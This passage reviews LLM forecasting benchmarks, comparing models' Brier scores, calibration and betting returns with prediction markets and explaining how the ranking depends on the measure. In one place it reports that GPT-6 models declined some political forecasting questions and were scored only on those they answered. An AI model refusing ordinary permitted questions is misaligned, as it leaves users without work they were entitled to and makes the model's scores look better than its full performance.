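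A year later, the best models roughly matched a prediction market. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them sports events. The table shows five of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, and the return is what a bettor got back for each dollar staked on the model's advice.

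| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

GPT-5's lead over the market was smaller than the 0.006 margin of error on each score, and the models had seen the market's prices. The models' ranking also changed with the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 was third on the Brier score but best calibrated, while Grok 4 was second on the Brier score and fourth on returns.

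The return measure has some of the same problems as single answers. The bettor stakes a dollar on "yes" if the model's probability is above the market price, and on "no" if it is below. At a price of 60 cents, forecasts of 61% and 99% therefore earn the same return. Like accuracy, the return depends on which side of a threshold the probability falls, but the threshold is the market price instead of 50%. Even a bettor who followed GPT-5's forecasts lost about 6 cents on the dollar.

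In more recent tests, rankings also vary by measure. Chai and colleagues compared agents on three tests in August and September 2026, with questions including 229 from ForecastBench that had resolved by 16 September. They trained two versions of their own model, DeepForecaster, with the graded-reasoning method.

| Agent | FutureX single-choice accuracy | ForecastBench Brier score | Polymarket accuracy | Polymarket Brier score |
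|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 0.184 | 69.8% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.7% | 0.199 | 76.2% | 0.153 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 0.175 | 73.0% | 0.172 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 81.1% | 0.151 | 77.0% | 0.147 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 82.9% | 0.176 | 77.0% | 0.160 |

Kimi K2.6 was the most accurate on FutureX's single-choice questions, but DeepForecaster-PPO had the best Brier scores on the other two tests. The two versions of DeepForecaster each answered 97 of the 126 Polymarket questions correctly, yet their Brier scores differed by 0.013. Human forecasts did better than every agent on the Polymarket questions, with a Brier score of 0.134 and an accuracy of 81.7%.

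In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on FABench, a set of 287 questions to be forecast as of 1 July 2026. The agents could search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a score equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.173, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind at about 0.181, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.110 against 0.058. The GPT-6 models declined to answer some political questions, and Wang and colleagues scored each agent only on the questions it answered. ForecastBench instead replaces a missing forecast with the crowd's forecast or with 50%, so every model has a score on every question.

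On the 54 FABench questions that matched a Polymarket contract, the leading agents did about as well as the market price, and the best three did slightly better. The largest lead corresponds to a Brier score gap of roughly 0.02. If an agent's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points, the standard error of the gap over 54 questions is also about 0.02, so the lead is weak evidence that any agent can beat the market.

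Wang and colleagues also looked for failures by picking out questions on which the models' average Brier score was above 0.25. They found 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, where this was true both with and without search. But for a single forecast, a Brier score above 0.25 means only that the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 25% or 75% would be on the wrong side a quarter of the time, so the count alone doesn't show poor forecasting. The agents' research records are better evidence, and they include cases in which agents trusted a specific rumour over a newer official statement.
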